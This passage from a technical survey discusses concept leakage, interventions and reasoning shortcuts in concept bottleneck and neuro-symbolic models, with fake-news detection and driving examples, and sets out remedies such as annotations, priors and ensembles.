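The two papers disagree more about what the states are for than about the facts. If a radiologist mainly wants accurate predictions and a way to tell the model that she can see bone spurs, Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is persuasive. It is much weaker if the states are supposed to be the reasons for the label, because leaked information affects the label without appearing among the reasons.

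He replies that an incomplete list of states cannot fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. It seems that such a list can omit features that determine the correct label and still fully explain the label the model gives. A hard bottleneck without "scales" may mislabel a lizard, but a reader can still trace how that label follows from the listed states.

A good response to corrections does not show that leakage is harmless either. Parisini and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out leakage, although a bad response proves that a model leaks. Their main example is the *concept embedding model*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. It represents each state by a vector instead of one number, and training exposes it to corrections so that it learns to respond to them. On the bird photographs, these models kept essentially the same accuracy when researchers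 removed up to 90% of the attributes, so the labels can hardly have depended much on the removed attributes.

Espinosa Zarlenga counts a bypass as a form of leakage too, which would make LOREN and NSLM leaky by design. Some designers add a bypass to make up for an incomplete list, but this has its own drawbacks, discussed later.

### Changing a state to see what happens

An intervention can test dependence directly because it changes a hidden state and leaves the input alone. The experimenter should set the state to a wrong value as well as the right one. Correcting a mistaken state shows whether people can improve the label, but if the state was already right, only a wrong value can show whether the label depends on it.

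In NSLM and LOREN, the experimenter would also have to hold the new value fixed, or the next round of inference would overwrite it. If a post has two active states, the experimenter has to switch both off together. If the label stays "fake" with every state switched off, the bypass was enough to produce it.

Interventions on soft bottlenecks also have a technical problem. Many of these models store each state as an unbounded number and convert it to a probability, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to infinity. The usual workaround is to set a state to the 95th percentile of the values the model has produced for it to mark it as present, or to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the values for present and absent states are distributed, so the label network may receive a value typical of neither.

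### Correcting one state and updating the rest

Most bottleneck models treat the states as independent given the input. If $S$ is the set of states that a user has corrected and $\bar S$ the set of all the others, independence means

$$p(c_{\bar S} \mid x, c_S) = p(c_{\bar S} \mid x)$$

so a correction reveals nothing about the other states. A birdwatcher who tells such a model that a bird has a black crown leaves its estimate for a black throat untouched, although the two usually go together.

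The latent classes in Park's model, which dates from November 2026, are there to solve this problem. Within a class the attributes are independent, but uncertainty about the class links them. Let $\pi_k(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ the probability of attribute $j$ in that class. When a user reveals the attributes in $S$, the model computes how well each class predicted them and reweights the classes by Bayes' rule:

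$$L_k = \prod_{j \in S} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1 - p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1 - c_j}, \qquad \pi_k(x, c_S) = \frac{\pi_k(x)\, L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l(x)\, L_l}$$

The update is exact, and it sets the probability of any other attribute to the average of its probabilities in the classes, weighted by the new class weights.

Suppose there are only two classes, "dark bird" with probability 0.3 and "other bird" with probability 0.7. A black crown has probability 0.9 in the dark class and 0.2 in the other, and so do black underparts. A black throat has probability 0.8 in the dark class and 0.1 in the other. Before any correction, the probability of a black crown is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the model's best guess is that the crown is not black. The user says that it is. The weight of the dark class becomes 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.31 to 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.1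 = 0.56. The model now infers a black throat that nobody has mentioned. If the user then adds that the underparts are *not* black, the dark class loses most of its weight again:

| | Dark class | Black crown | Black throat | Black underparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| User: crown is black | 0.66 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| User: underparts are not black | 0.19 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

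With independent states, the probability of a black throat would have stayed at 0.31 throughout.

Park calls this an exact intervention, but it differs from the causal test described above. The model uses the user's correction as evidence to update several states at once. If the label then changes, the cause may be the corrected state or any of the others that changed. Updating the other states is the right choice for someone who wants the best label after a few corrections. But to test whether the label depends on the black crown, an experimenter would have to change the crown and hold the other states fixed.

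### How well the corrections work

Park compared the model with a hard bottleneck, which treats states as independent, and with stochastic concept bottleneck models, which link the states through a normal distribution and have to approximate how correcting one state changes the others. Before any correction, Park's model correctly identified the species in 72.35% of the bird photographs, against 67.26% for the hard bottleneck and 69.85% for the better stochastic model. Its label network receives only zeros and ones, so the gain did not depend on values between them.

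Park then simulated a user who always corrects the attribute with the least certain prediction. After five corrections, accuracy on the birds was 96.9% for Park's model, 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the hard bottleneck. Averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, accuracy was 99.3% for Park's model and 96.0% for the hard bottleneck. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 84.5% and 81.9%, and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, they were 51.0% and 45.2%.

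The results on bird photographs probably make the method look better than it is, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a few true values nearly identify the species. Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from training the label network on true attributes as well as inferred ones, much as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. This extra training helped every model that Park tried it on. When all three models had it, Park's averaged 84.5%, the stochastic model 84.0% and the hard bottleneck 82.9%. When none had it, the stochastic model was slightly ahead of Park's, at 83.0% against 82.7%. The exact update has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds for a round of corrections, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 seconds for the stochastic model.

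Real users make mistakes, and the links between states help limit the effect of those mistakes. Park flipped each simulated answer with a probability of 20%. When the models treated every answer as correct, they all averaged about 82% or 83% on the birds. Park's model can instead allow for errors in the update, so that an answer that fits badly with the others has little effect on the class weights. This raised its average to 93.7%, while no other model exceeded 84.0%.

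Without a bypass, one can also see the dependence directly in the label network if it is simple enough. Park's is linear, with a weight for each attribute and species, and a species' score is the weighted sum of the attributes. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the absence of two attributes, a solid belly pattern and a solid breast pattern, so a list of active states would have left out the strongest evidence.

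### Training on shuffled states

A model that links its states could leak more than one that keeps them independent, because the links can also carry hidden information. Park checked this by shuffling the attribute annotations among the training images and retraining each model. Every image kept its correct label but received another image's attributes, so the attributes contained no information about it. A model that has to predict the label through the annotated attributes should then do no better than chance.

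On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, Park's model and the hard bottleneck both scored 1.0%, and a stochastic model scored 5.0%. The *label-free* bottleneck model, which takes its list of attributes from a language model and passes unrounded scores to its label network, reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% with the correct attributes. Its label network evidently used the scores as a description of the image without relying on what the attributes meant. The model showed the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where revealing the true values of 50 attributes lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the accuracy of Park's model rose from 87.7% to 89.9%.

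## Do the hidden states mean what their names say?

A classifier's final label can depend entirely on the hidden states even if those states mean something other than their names. A designer names one output of a network "red light", but training adjusts that output only to make the final labels correct. If an output with a different meaning would give the same labels, training does not favour the intended meaning.

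A model that settles on the other meaning has taken a reasoning shortcut. Leakage, by contrast, can occur even when every state is right.

### Pedestrians and red lights

In the driving task, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The table shows which states three different models would report:

| In the street | Correct model | Model that swaps the states | Model that merges the states | Label |
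|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | None | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

All three models get every label right. Even a training set with every possible street scene would not distinguish them, because they always give the same output about whether to stop.

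The difference matters when someone uses the states with another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians. Both faulty models classify a lone pedestrian as a red light, so in an emergency the ambulance would drive on, even though its rule is correct and the system applies it correctly.

Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the pedestrian state is active. In the model that swaps the states, this proves only that the car stops at red lights.

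A shortcut can also mislead people without changing the rule. For example, a system may stop for a pedestrian but give a red light as the reason. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols.

Suppose a platform deletes fake news posts with altered pictures (manipulation) but only adds a note to those with borrowed pictures (repurposing). A detector that swapped the two hidden states would still correctly label all these posts as fake, but the platform would delete the posts with borrowed pictures and add notes to those with altered ones.

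None of this matters to someone who needs only the labels. Marconato and colleagues note that a shortcut doesn't reduce the labels' accuracy or their consistency with the rules.

### Why unlimited data need not help

In general, if the designers' rule gives the same label to several combinations of states, a model with wrong states can fit the labels as well as a model with the right ones. This holds even if the true labels follow from the true states exactly by this rule, the training data are unlimited, and the network can learn any mapping from inputs to states. The problem is called *non-identifiability*, which means that the data cannot single out the right solution.

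A correct network can be changed so that its hidden states indicate only a red light for a scene that contains only a pedestrian, while it behaves as before on every other scene. A pedestrian and a red light both entail "stop", so the changed network fits the labels exactly as well as the original. More labelled scenes cannot distinguish the two networks, because each label is only "stop" or "go".

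Fake-news data violate the first assumption. If NSLM's states had exactly their intended meanings, the rule would classify a fake post as "real" whenever it paired a false sentence with a genuine, fitting photograph, and the training loss would rise. Training therefore pushes the states to indicate a fault that isn't there, and the intended meanings are not even among the solutions that best fit the data.

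### Counting the wrong solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the shortcuts that a rule allows. Let $g$ be the true combination of states, $\alpha(g)$ the combination the model reports for it, and $\beta$ the rule that turns a combination into a label. The remapping $\alpha$ preserves the labels if $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$ for every combination in the data, so the number of shortcuts is

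$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}\big\} - 1$$

The 1 at the end is subtracted to exclude the intended solution, in which $\alpha(g) = g$. The formula counts only *deterministic* remappings, which always report the same combination for the same true states. It also assumes that each input has one true combination and that each combination has one label.

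If the data contain every combination and $M$ of them entail the same label, the model can map each of those $M$ to any of the $M$, which gives $M^M$ possibilities for that label. The sum equals the product of these numbers over all the labels.

Under NSLM's rule, one combination entails "real" and seven entail "fake":

$$1^1 \times 7^7 = 823{,}543$$

One of these remappings is the intended one, and the other 823,542 are shortcuts. The driving rule with two states allows $3^3 = 27$ remappings. For a claim with three phrases, LOREN's rule allows $1 \times 7^7 \times 19^{19}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$. The count is higher still if some combinations never occur in training, because the labels then don't constrain which hidden states the model outputs for them.

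These numbers measure how much error is possible, not how likely it is. Most of the 823,543 remappings are bizarre. One, for example, reports manipulation for posts that are only repurposed, repurposing for posts with all three faults, and everything else correctly. A network is unlikely to learn that by accident. But a few are about as simple as the intended solution, such as swapping two names or marking all three states as present in every fake post. Real architectures also rule out many remappings, because NSLM gives each state different evidence and LOREN uses the same encoder for every phrase.

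A quick test identifies some of the risky rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that a task has shortcuts if swapping two concepts turns one valid solution into another. NSLM's rule fails this test for every pair of its states, and so does the driving rule. A task that passes can still have other kinds of shortcuts.

If the count is zero and the same assumptions hold, then for methods such as DeepProbLog, any model that fits the labels as well as possible must have the right states.

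### Phrases that copy the verdict

Chen and colleagues compared LOREN's states with human judgements, which gives direct evidence of what the states mean. They picked 100 refuted claims at random and marked by hand the phrases that made each claim false, an average of 1.26 per claim. *Precision* is the share of the phrases LOREN marked as refuted that were false. *Recall* is the share of the false phrases that LOREN marked. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only when both are high.

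LOREN was trained with three different priors. The standard prior comes from the inference model that compares each local premise with the claim. A second prior uses LOREN's attention weights to select one or two suspicious phrases, then marks those as refuted and the rest as not refuted. The uniform prior gives "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" equal probability for every phrase, so it doesn't indicate which phrase is false.

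| Prior | Output label correct | Rule-derived label correct | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model | 81.14% | 79.66% | 96.11% | 75.8 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| Suspicious phrases | 80.93% | 80.44% | 97.25% | 70.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| Uniform | 80.85% | 80.74% | 97.08% | 34.1 | 78.8 | 46.1 |

The uniform prior scores higher than the standard one on agreement and on the accuracy of the rule-derived label. But its F1 score is far lower, because it leads LOREN to give every phrase in a claim the same verdict.

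This copying satisfies the rule perfectly, because when all of a claim's phrases have the same label (supported, refuted or unknown), the rule gives the claim that label too. For the claim about the 2020 election, a model that copied its verdict would mark "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election" all as refuted, so the reader would learn nothing beyond the verdict.

LOREN's precision of 34.1% is about what one would expect if it copied a refuted claim's label to every phrase. Claims have 3.3 phrases on average, and about 1.26 are false in a refuted claim, so marking every phrase as false should be right roughly 38% of the time.

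Marra and colleagues describe a solution whose hidden states are even less informative than LOREN's copied states, which at least contain the verdict. A network has to read three images of digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this by reading every image as 0.

With the uniform prior, LOREN still built the premise "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election" and passed it to the encoder, so the encoder had the evidence it needed to single out "won". The encoder probably learned to copy the true label because it also receives that label during training, and copying is easier than comparing sentences.

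A prior that treats phrases differently seems to be enough to prevent this, even if it contains little information about inference. The prior based on suspicious phrases scored 71.4, and with only 100 claims, the difference from 74.3 could be due to chance. The fall to 46.1 is much too large to be chance. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts affect models at least when their training losses neither measure the quality of the states nor correlate with it. The standard prior gives LOREN's loss a term that correlates with this quality, and the uniform prior removes that term.

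LOREN collapsed in the same way when Chen and colleagues blanked out the answers in its local premises. The F1 score fell quickly. With every answer blanked, precision was 36.0% and recall was 80.5%, close to the results with the uniform prior.

As the premises got worse, the accuracy of the rule-derived label moved *closer* to the accuracy of the output label. Chen and colleagues attribute this to phrase verification having degenerated into claim verification. They had introduced the rule-derived label's accuracy as a measure of the explanations' overall quality, but it cannot detect this failure.

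Even the standard version of LOREN is right about individual phrases much less often than its 96% agreement might suggest. About a quarter of the phrases it marked as refuted were not at fault, and it missed about a quarter of the phrases that were. The check covers only refuted claims, so it doesn't show whether LOREN picks the right phrase when it marks evidence as missing.

### NSLM's unchecked states

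Dong and colleagues evaluated NSLM's states by the accuracy of the rule-derived label, once with the hard rule and once with the soft rule. They say these figures measure the overall quality of the learned states, but LOREN did best on this kind of score when its phrases were useless as explanations. They report no human check of the individual states apart from a discussion of four posts, all of them fake. Those posts cannot show how often "image manipulation" is active when nobody has altered the image.

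NSLM shares the two features that probably led LOREN to copy its verdict: an uninformative prior and an encoder that receives the true label during training. But NSLM's three branches use different evidence, and the published examples show that its states can take different values for the same post, so it does not always copy the label into all three states.

Subtler shortcuts would fit the published results just as well. In the Weibo dataset, the real posts come from a news agency, whose photographs may differ from ordinary users' pictures in compression and quality. A "manipulation" state that responded to any picture unlike an agency photograph would often be active for fake posts and inactive for real ones. In those cases it would satisfy the rule, and a reader would take its activation as evidence of tampering.

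These states are hard to recognise, which kept Dong and colleagues from annotating them and also makes the finished model hard to check. However, testing a few hundred posts takes far less work than annotating a training set.

### How often models take shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on benchmark tasks that come with the true states, which let them evaluate the predicted labels and states separately.

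One task was to say whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. The network received the three true bits as its input, so it could have got the hidden states right by copying the bits. But four combinations of bits give each label, and replacing a combination with any other that has the same label leaves the prediction correct. This allows $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ remappings. The researchers trained each method repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and all of these models had learned a shortcut.

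Another task was to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included every pair of digits. When the networks read both images together, the share of near-perfect models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an example of such a shortcut, in which a network could output 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10 without learning to read digits. When the researchers made each digit's state depend only on that digit, the share fell to 0% for all three methods.

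That restriction was not enough once the training data omitted most pairs. In a third task, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can then exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum in the training data right. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for this task and for a driving task with real dashcam images:

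| Task | Method | Labels | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog, with annotated states | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Random guessing would score well above 0.3, so the networks had evidently learned to tell the digits apart but assigned the wrong label to nearly all of them.

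The driving results are closer to a real application, with 21 yes/no states and four possible actions, but they are harder to interpret. A low score for the states can mean that the model took a shortcut or that the states are hard to see. Even a network trained directly on the annotated states reached only 60.3, and some of the annotations were poor. So difficulty probably explains much of the gap between the scores and 100, and the missing annotations explain the 21 points between 39.4 and 60.5. For some actions, DeepProbLog reported the same combination of states whatever was in the picture, which looks like a shortcut.

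Annotating the states also lowered the label score, from 71.4 to 68.2. An engineer who chose between the two models by label accuracy would therefore pick the one with the worse states.

Learning good states remains far from solved in both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models, according to tests on rsbench, a 2024 suite of tasks prone to shortcuts. Bortolotti et al., in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied models that must also learn their rules. They reported that existing methods often fail to meet the conditions for identifying the concepts, even when several remedies are combined.

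We can't infer from these results how common shortcuts are in practice. Researchers designed several of the tasks to make shortcuts possible, and the tasks with handwritten digits are much simpler than detecting fake news. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### Possible but not inevitable

They also concede that a rule which allows shortcuts does not force a model to take one. In some cases, the labels are provably enough to learn the true states. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, consider a single classifier that reads several inputs one at a time, such as two images of digits. It is trained only on the labels that a known rule produces from the inputs' true states. The states can be learned from these labels if and only if the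 rule gives a different label for each state that all the inputs could share.

When the label is the sum of two digits, it exposes misread digits. For example, a classifier that reads sevens as ones will answer 2 instead of 14 when given two sevens. But when the label is whether two bits differ, a classifier can get every label right even if all its hidden states are wrong, because it can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 without changing the answer.

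LOREN's rule also passes, since it gives different labels to claims whose phrases are all supported, all refuted and all unknown. LOREN also uses one encoder for all phrases. But it does not meet the other conditions of the proof, so it copied the verdict when the prior was uninformative.

The proof requires the classifier to read each input on its own. An encoder that received only the phrase "Donald Trump" and its premise could not detect that the word "won" makes the claim false, so it could not copy the verdict. LOREN does not meet this requirement, because its encoder also receives the evidence for the whole claim and the claim's label. The proof also requires the inputs to be independent draws, so that some claims consist entirely of false phrases. In practice, false claims usually contain just one false phrase.

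The guarantee can be weak even where it applies. For some rules with $M$ states per label, the bound on the state error grows with the $M$-th root of the label error. With three states, a label error of 0.1% could then allow a state error on the order of 10%.

Experiments also show that models don't use every available shortcut. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic tasks from rsbench, with ten training runs per task. In 40,000 test evaluations, the networks gave a correct label from wrong digits only 94 times. No shortcuts appeared for twelve other label values that were ambiguous for this architecture according to the theory.

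All 94 cases occurred where the product of the digits was zero. If one digit is 0, misreading the others does not change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had this effect instead of 0, every shortcut occurred where a digit was 7. Many of the 94 cases may be ordinary misreadings that happened not to affect the product, since independent errors at the networks' usual rates would have produced 6.2 cases per run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed.

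The low total is encouraging for arithmetic, but less so for LOREN and NSLM. In LOREN's rule, one refuted phrase settles the label whatever the other phrases are, just as one zero makes a whole product zero. In NSLM's rule, any state that is present settles the label in the same way. Zero is only one of many possible products in Xu's tasks, but every "refuted" label in LOREN and every "fake" label in NSLM can be settled by a single phrase or state.

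## How can the intended meanings be secured?

Designers can look for shortcuts before training, since the rule and the combinations of states in the data determine which remappings fit the labels. The number of remappings soon grows too large to test each one. Three yes/no states allow $8^8$, or about 17 million, and five allow $32^{32}$, or about $10^{48}$. Marconato and colleagues describe a program called countrss that instead writes the conditions on a remapping as one logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, the program assumes that the model infers each state separately.

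Often it is enough to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, from April 2026, proves that this question is *coNP-complete* for networks whose outputs each stand for one fixed thing, though possibly the wrong one. Anyone can quickly check a proposed shortcut, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every rule, that there are none. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard. These results describe worst cases, and real tasks can be easier. The paper's solver took about half a second on a driving task with 21 states, though it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts.

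A few annotations can sometimes remove many shortcuts. Suppose NSLM's three branches have each learned to detect a different fault, but nobody knows which branch detects which. The rule treats the faults alike, so all six ways of assigning the names fit the labels. Once a person finds out what the first branch detects, two ways remain, and checking the second branch leaves one. In general, with $k$ shortcuts and $r$ possible answers to each query, any strategy needs at least $\log_r(k+1)$ queries, rounded up, to guarantee success. Here $k=5$ and $r=3$, so the minimum is $\log_3 6$, which rounds up to 2.

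In the worst case, a person has to ask about every output that the shortcuts leave open. The only repair procedure that worked on the driving task had to fix the meaning of all 21 states. The NSLM example also depends on each branch having learned to detect a genuine fault. If a branch responds to any picture unlike an agency photograph, none of the three faults is a good description of what it detects.

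### Separate evidence for each state

Designers can rule out most remappings by giving each state its own evidence. Let $g_k$ be 1 if fault $k$ is present and 0 if not. Suppose the model computes state $k$ only from evidence that depends on $g_k$ and nothing else, so that the value it infers is some function $\alpha_k(g_k)$. There are four such functions: correct, reversed, always on and always off. Three states then allow $4^3 = 64$ remappings instead of 17 million.

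Suppose also that the data include posts with no fault and posts with each fault alone, and that the model gets every label right by the "any present" rule. Then only the intended meanings are left:

1. A post with no fault is real, so no state can be active, and $\alpha_k(0) = 0$ for every $k$.
2. A post with only fault $k$ is fake, so some state must be active. By step 1 it cannot be any of the others, so $\alpha_k(1) = 1$.
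3. Every $\alpha_k$ therefore turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, which is the intended meaning.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general result about several classifiers that each read their own input. The result must hold for any data distribution, so it needs stronger conditions. If each classifier reads one input, the label must change whenever a single classifier changes its answer. The "any present" rule fails this condition, because the label stays the same when the first fault changes but a second is present. The proof above avoids this problem by requiring posts with a single fault.

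The proof fails without posts in which repurposing occurs alone. If borrowed pictures never matched their new text, every post with repurposing would also have an inconsistency. Real posts would still train the model to keep the repurposing state off when nobody has borrowed a picture. But when somebody has, the inconsistency would already make the post fake, so the label would be right whether the repurposing state was on or off, and the model could always leave it off. The Johannesburg photograph, which fits its false caption, shows that repurposing does occur alone, but a dataset needs enough posts like it to affect training.

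The proof also fails if the branches share inputs, as NSLM's do. The text goes to both the inconsistency branch and the repurposing branch, and the picture goes to both the manipulation branch and the inconsistency branch. If fake posts tend to be written informally, the inconsistency branch can learn to respond to style. Its state then turns on for an informal post whose only fault is an altered picture. The classifier still labels the post correctly, and the manipulation state can stay off. During training, every branch also receives the true label, so all three could copy it.

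NSLM's designers could stop giving the branches the label, but they could not fully separate the other inputs, because inconsistency is a relation between the text and the picture. Marconato and colleagues note a similar limit in driving. A network can process the pedestrian and the traffic light separately only if something first locates them in the image, and the tools that do this make mistakes.

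### A parallel from educational testing

Psychometricians face the same problem when they infer students' skills from test answers. In the DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy *and* gate"), experts list in advance which skills each question requires. Let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if student $i$ has skill $k$, and let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if question $j$ requires it. The student is equipped for the question if

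$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k a_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

equals 1, which means that no required skill is missing. An equipped student answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and any other student answers correctly only by a lucky guess. The probabilities of slips and guesses are separate numbers for each question.

If every question on a test of subtraction and fractions looks like ¾ − ¼, students with only one of the two skills have the same chance of a correct answer as students with neither. The three groups cannot be distinguished, however much data is collected. The test also needs a question that requires only subtraction, such as 7 − 2, and one that requires only fractions. Psychometricians have proved that the test must include at least one single-skill question for every skill. Because the rates of slips and guesses are also unknown, at least three questions must involve each skill.

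If a missing skill counts as a fault, the DINA rule is the same as the "any present" rule, because one fault is enough for a wrong answer. But a student answers many questions, while a post receives only one label. Examiners can also write the questions they need, whereas designers of a fake-news detector depend on finding posts with a single fault, unless they make some, for instance by altering the picture in a genuine post. The hidden states of these altered posts are known, but the alterations may not resemble those that circulate online.

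### Annotations and priors

The most direct remedy is to annotate the states in some of the training data, so that training penalises wrong states as well as wrong labels. Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network could get the annotated combinations of states right and the others wrong, so ruling out every shortcut may require annotated examples of every combination. With 21 yes/no states, there are more than two million combinations. Separate evidence helps here too, because a network whose only input is the traffic light can apply what it learned from one combination to all the others.

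Prototype methods need far fewer annotations. The network turns each input into a vector and averages the vectors of a state's annotated examples to form its *prototype*. It then infers a new input's state from the input's distance to the prototypes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a single annotated example per concept. According to a 2025 result that Marconato and colleagues summarise, one example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full annotation if inputs with the same concept form separate clusters. Handwritten sevens look alike, but manipulated pictures probably don't form such a cluster, since a swapped face and a retouched banknote have little in common.

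A prior can also favour the intended meanings, as LOREN's inference model did when it kept the states from copying the verdict. The prior need not be very accurate. Wang and colleagues trained networks to read digits from weighted sums of three digits, without giving them the weights. One system, Scallop, read only 21% of digits correctly when trained on the sums alone. When its digit network was first trained on 16 annotated digits, it reached 58%, and training on the sums then raised this to 97%. NSLM's designers could try something similar by replacing the random prior for manipulation with the output of an existing tampering detector, though the states might inherit the detector's errors.

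### More tasks and more rules

An extra label that depends on the states in a different way can rule out shortcuts that the first label allows. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both sums right by reading the digits as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger rules out this misreading but does not help much, since the network can still read the digits as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1.

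Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead, and state that only the correct reading then remains, but that isn't quite right for these two examples. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order. The sum, the product and the comparison together leave only the correct reading. So do two more examples of plain addition, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The network can only get the first right if it reads 5 correctly, and the other digits then follow.

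Extra rules work in the same way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) starts from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads each digit separately must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can misread 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The paper first adds the rule 0 + 2 = 2. Logically, this one rule is enough, because it forces the network to read 2 correctly, and the original sums then force it to read 3 and 4 correctly.

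Finding such a task or rule is difficult. In driving, the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once helps to separate red lights from pedestrians if the data include pedestrians crossing while the light is green for cars. In fake news detection, a platform that treats altered and borrowed pictures differently can use its records of those decisions as a second label. Human moderators must have made the decisions, because otherwise the detector's own errors would enter its training data.

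### Reconstruction and contrastive training

Two other remedies need no annotation. *Reconstruction* adds a network that rebuilds the input from the inferred states. If a model reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the state does not determine which digit to rebuild, so training penalises the merger. *Contrastive training* trains the model to give slightly changed copies of an input the same states and different inputs different states. It has no formal guarantee, but in practice it discourages such mergers and is easier to train.

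Neither method prevents swaps. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights loses no information, so it can still rebuild the scene. After training, a person can repair a clean swap by looking at some examples and exchanging the names, but renaming can't separate merged states.

Both remedies suit digits better than news posts. Three yes/no values are not enough to reconstruct a photograph, and even in driving, Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical without knowing where the objects are. Contrastive training depends on harmless changes to the input, which for pictures are usually crops, blurs and colour shifts. These are small manipulations too, and could remove the traces that NSLM's manipulation branch is meant to detect.

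Evidence from realistic tasks is discouraging so far. The survey by Marconato and colleagues (revised August 2026) reports results for four remedies on the driving task with real dashcam images: annotated states, prototypes, abductive learning and a penalty that spreads predictions over more combinations of states. None prevented all the shortcuts, although annotated states and prototypes both succeeded on simpler tasks with digits and geometric shapes.

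### Making the model admit its doubts

If the labels and the rule do not determine what a state means, the model can at least assign the state an uncertain probability. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks to predict the labels correctly while penalising them for inferring the same states. For a street with one pedestrian and a green light, one network may infer a pedestrian and another a red light, but all of them may infer the green light. Averaging their outputs then gives probabilities near one half for "pedestrian" and "red light" and near 1 for "green light". Five to ten networks are usually enough, though training them multiplies the computation required.

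A single network with independent states cannot learn to express doubt between "pedestrian" and "red light", for the same reason that it cannot express even odds between a red and a green light. Giving each state a probability of 0.5 would imply a 25% chance that neither is present, so training favors giving one of them, chosen at random, a probability close to 1 and the other a probability close to 0. Averaging several networks avoids this problem because each network has one of the two states on and gives "stop" a probability of 1.

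NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one network. It fills in the states step by step, using the values already filled in, so the states can depend on each other.

A third method needs no special training. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) takes an ordinary trained model and averages its output over all the ways of exchanging state values that leave every label unchanged. The method was tested on images of the digits 0 to 5, with labels that distinguished only three groups: 0, 1–2 and 3–5. On digits within the same group, the ordinary model had a *calibration error* (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 0.588. Averaging reduced this to 0.013 and left the label accuracy at 99.6%. NeSyDM reached 0.021 after ten times as much training, and the best fair version of BEARS reached 0.102. Averaging had an advantage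 in this comparison because it was given the exact list of permitted exchanges, while the other two had to learn their uncertainty through training.

Applied to NSLM's rule, the averaging would give every fake post the same accurate but useless explanation. The seven combinations with at least one fault are interchangeable under the rule, so each of the three faults would be present with probability 4/7, or about 57%. The rule and the label can't establish more than that without the evidence. NSLM's branches supply evidence, but the averaging would discard it.

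Uncertainty is more useful for choosing what to annotate, since a designer can ask people to annotate the states that the model is least certain about. Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS reduces the number of annotations needed to deal with shortcuts, whereas an ordinary model's uncertainty is a poor guide because the model is often confident about states it has got wrong.

### Letting other models annotate the states

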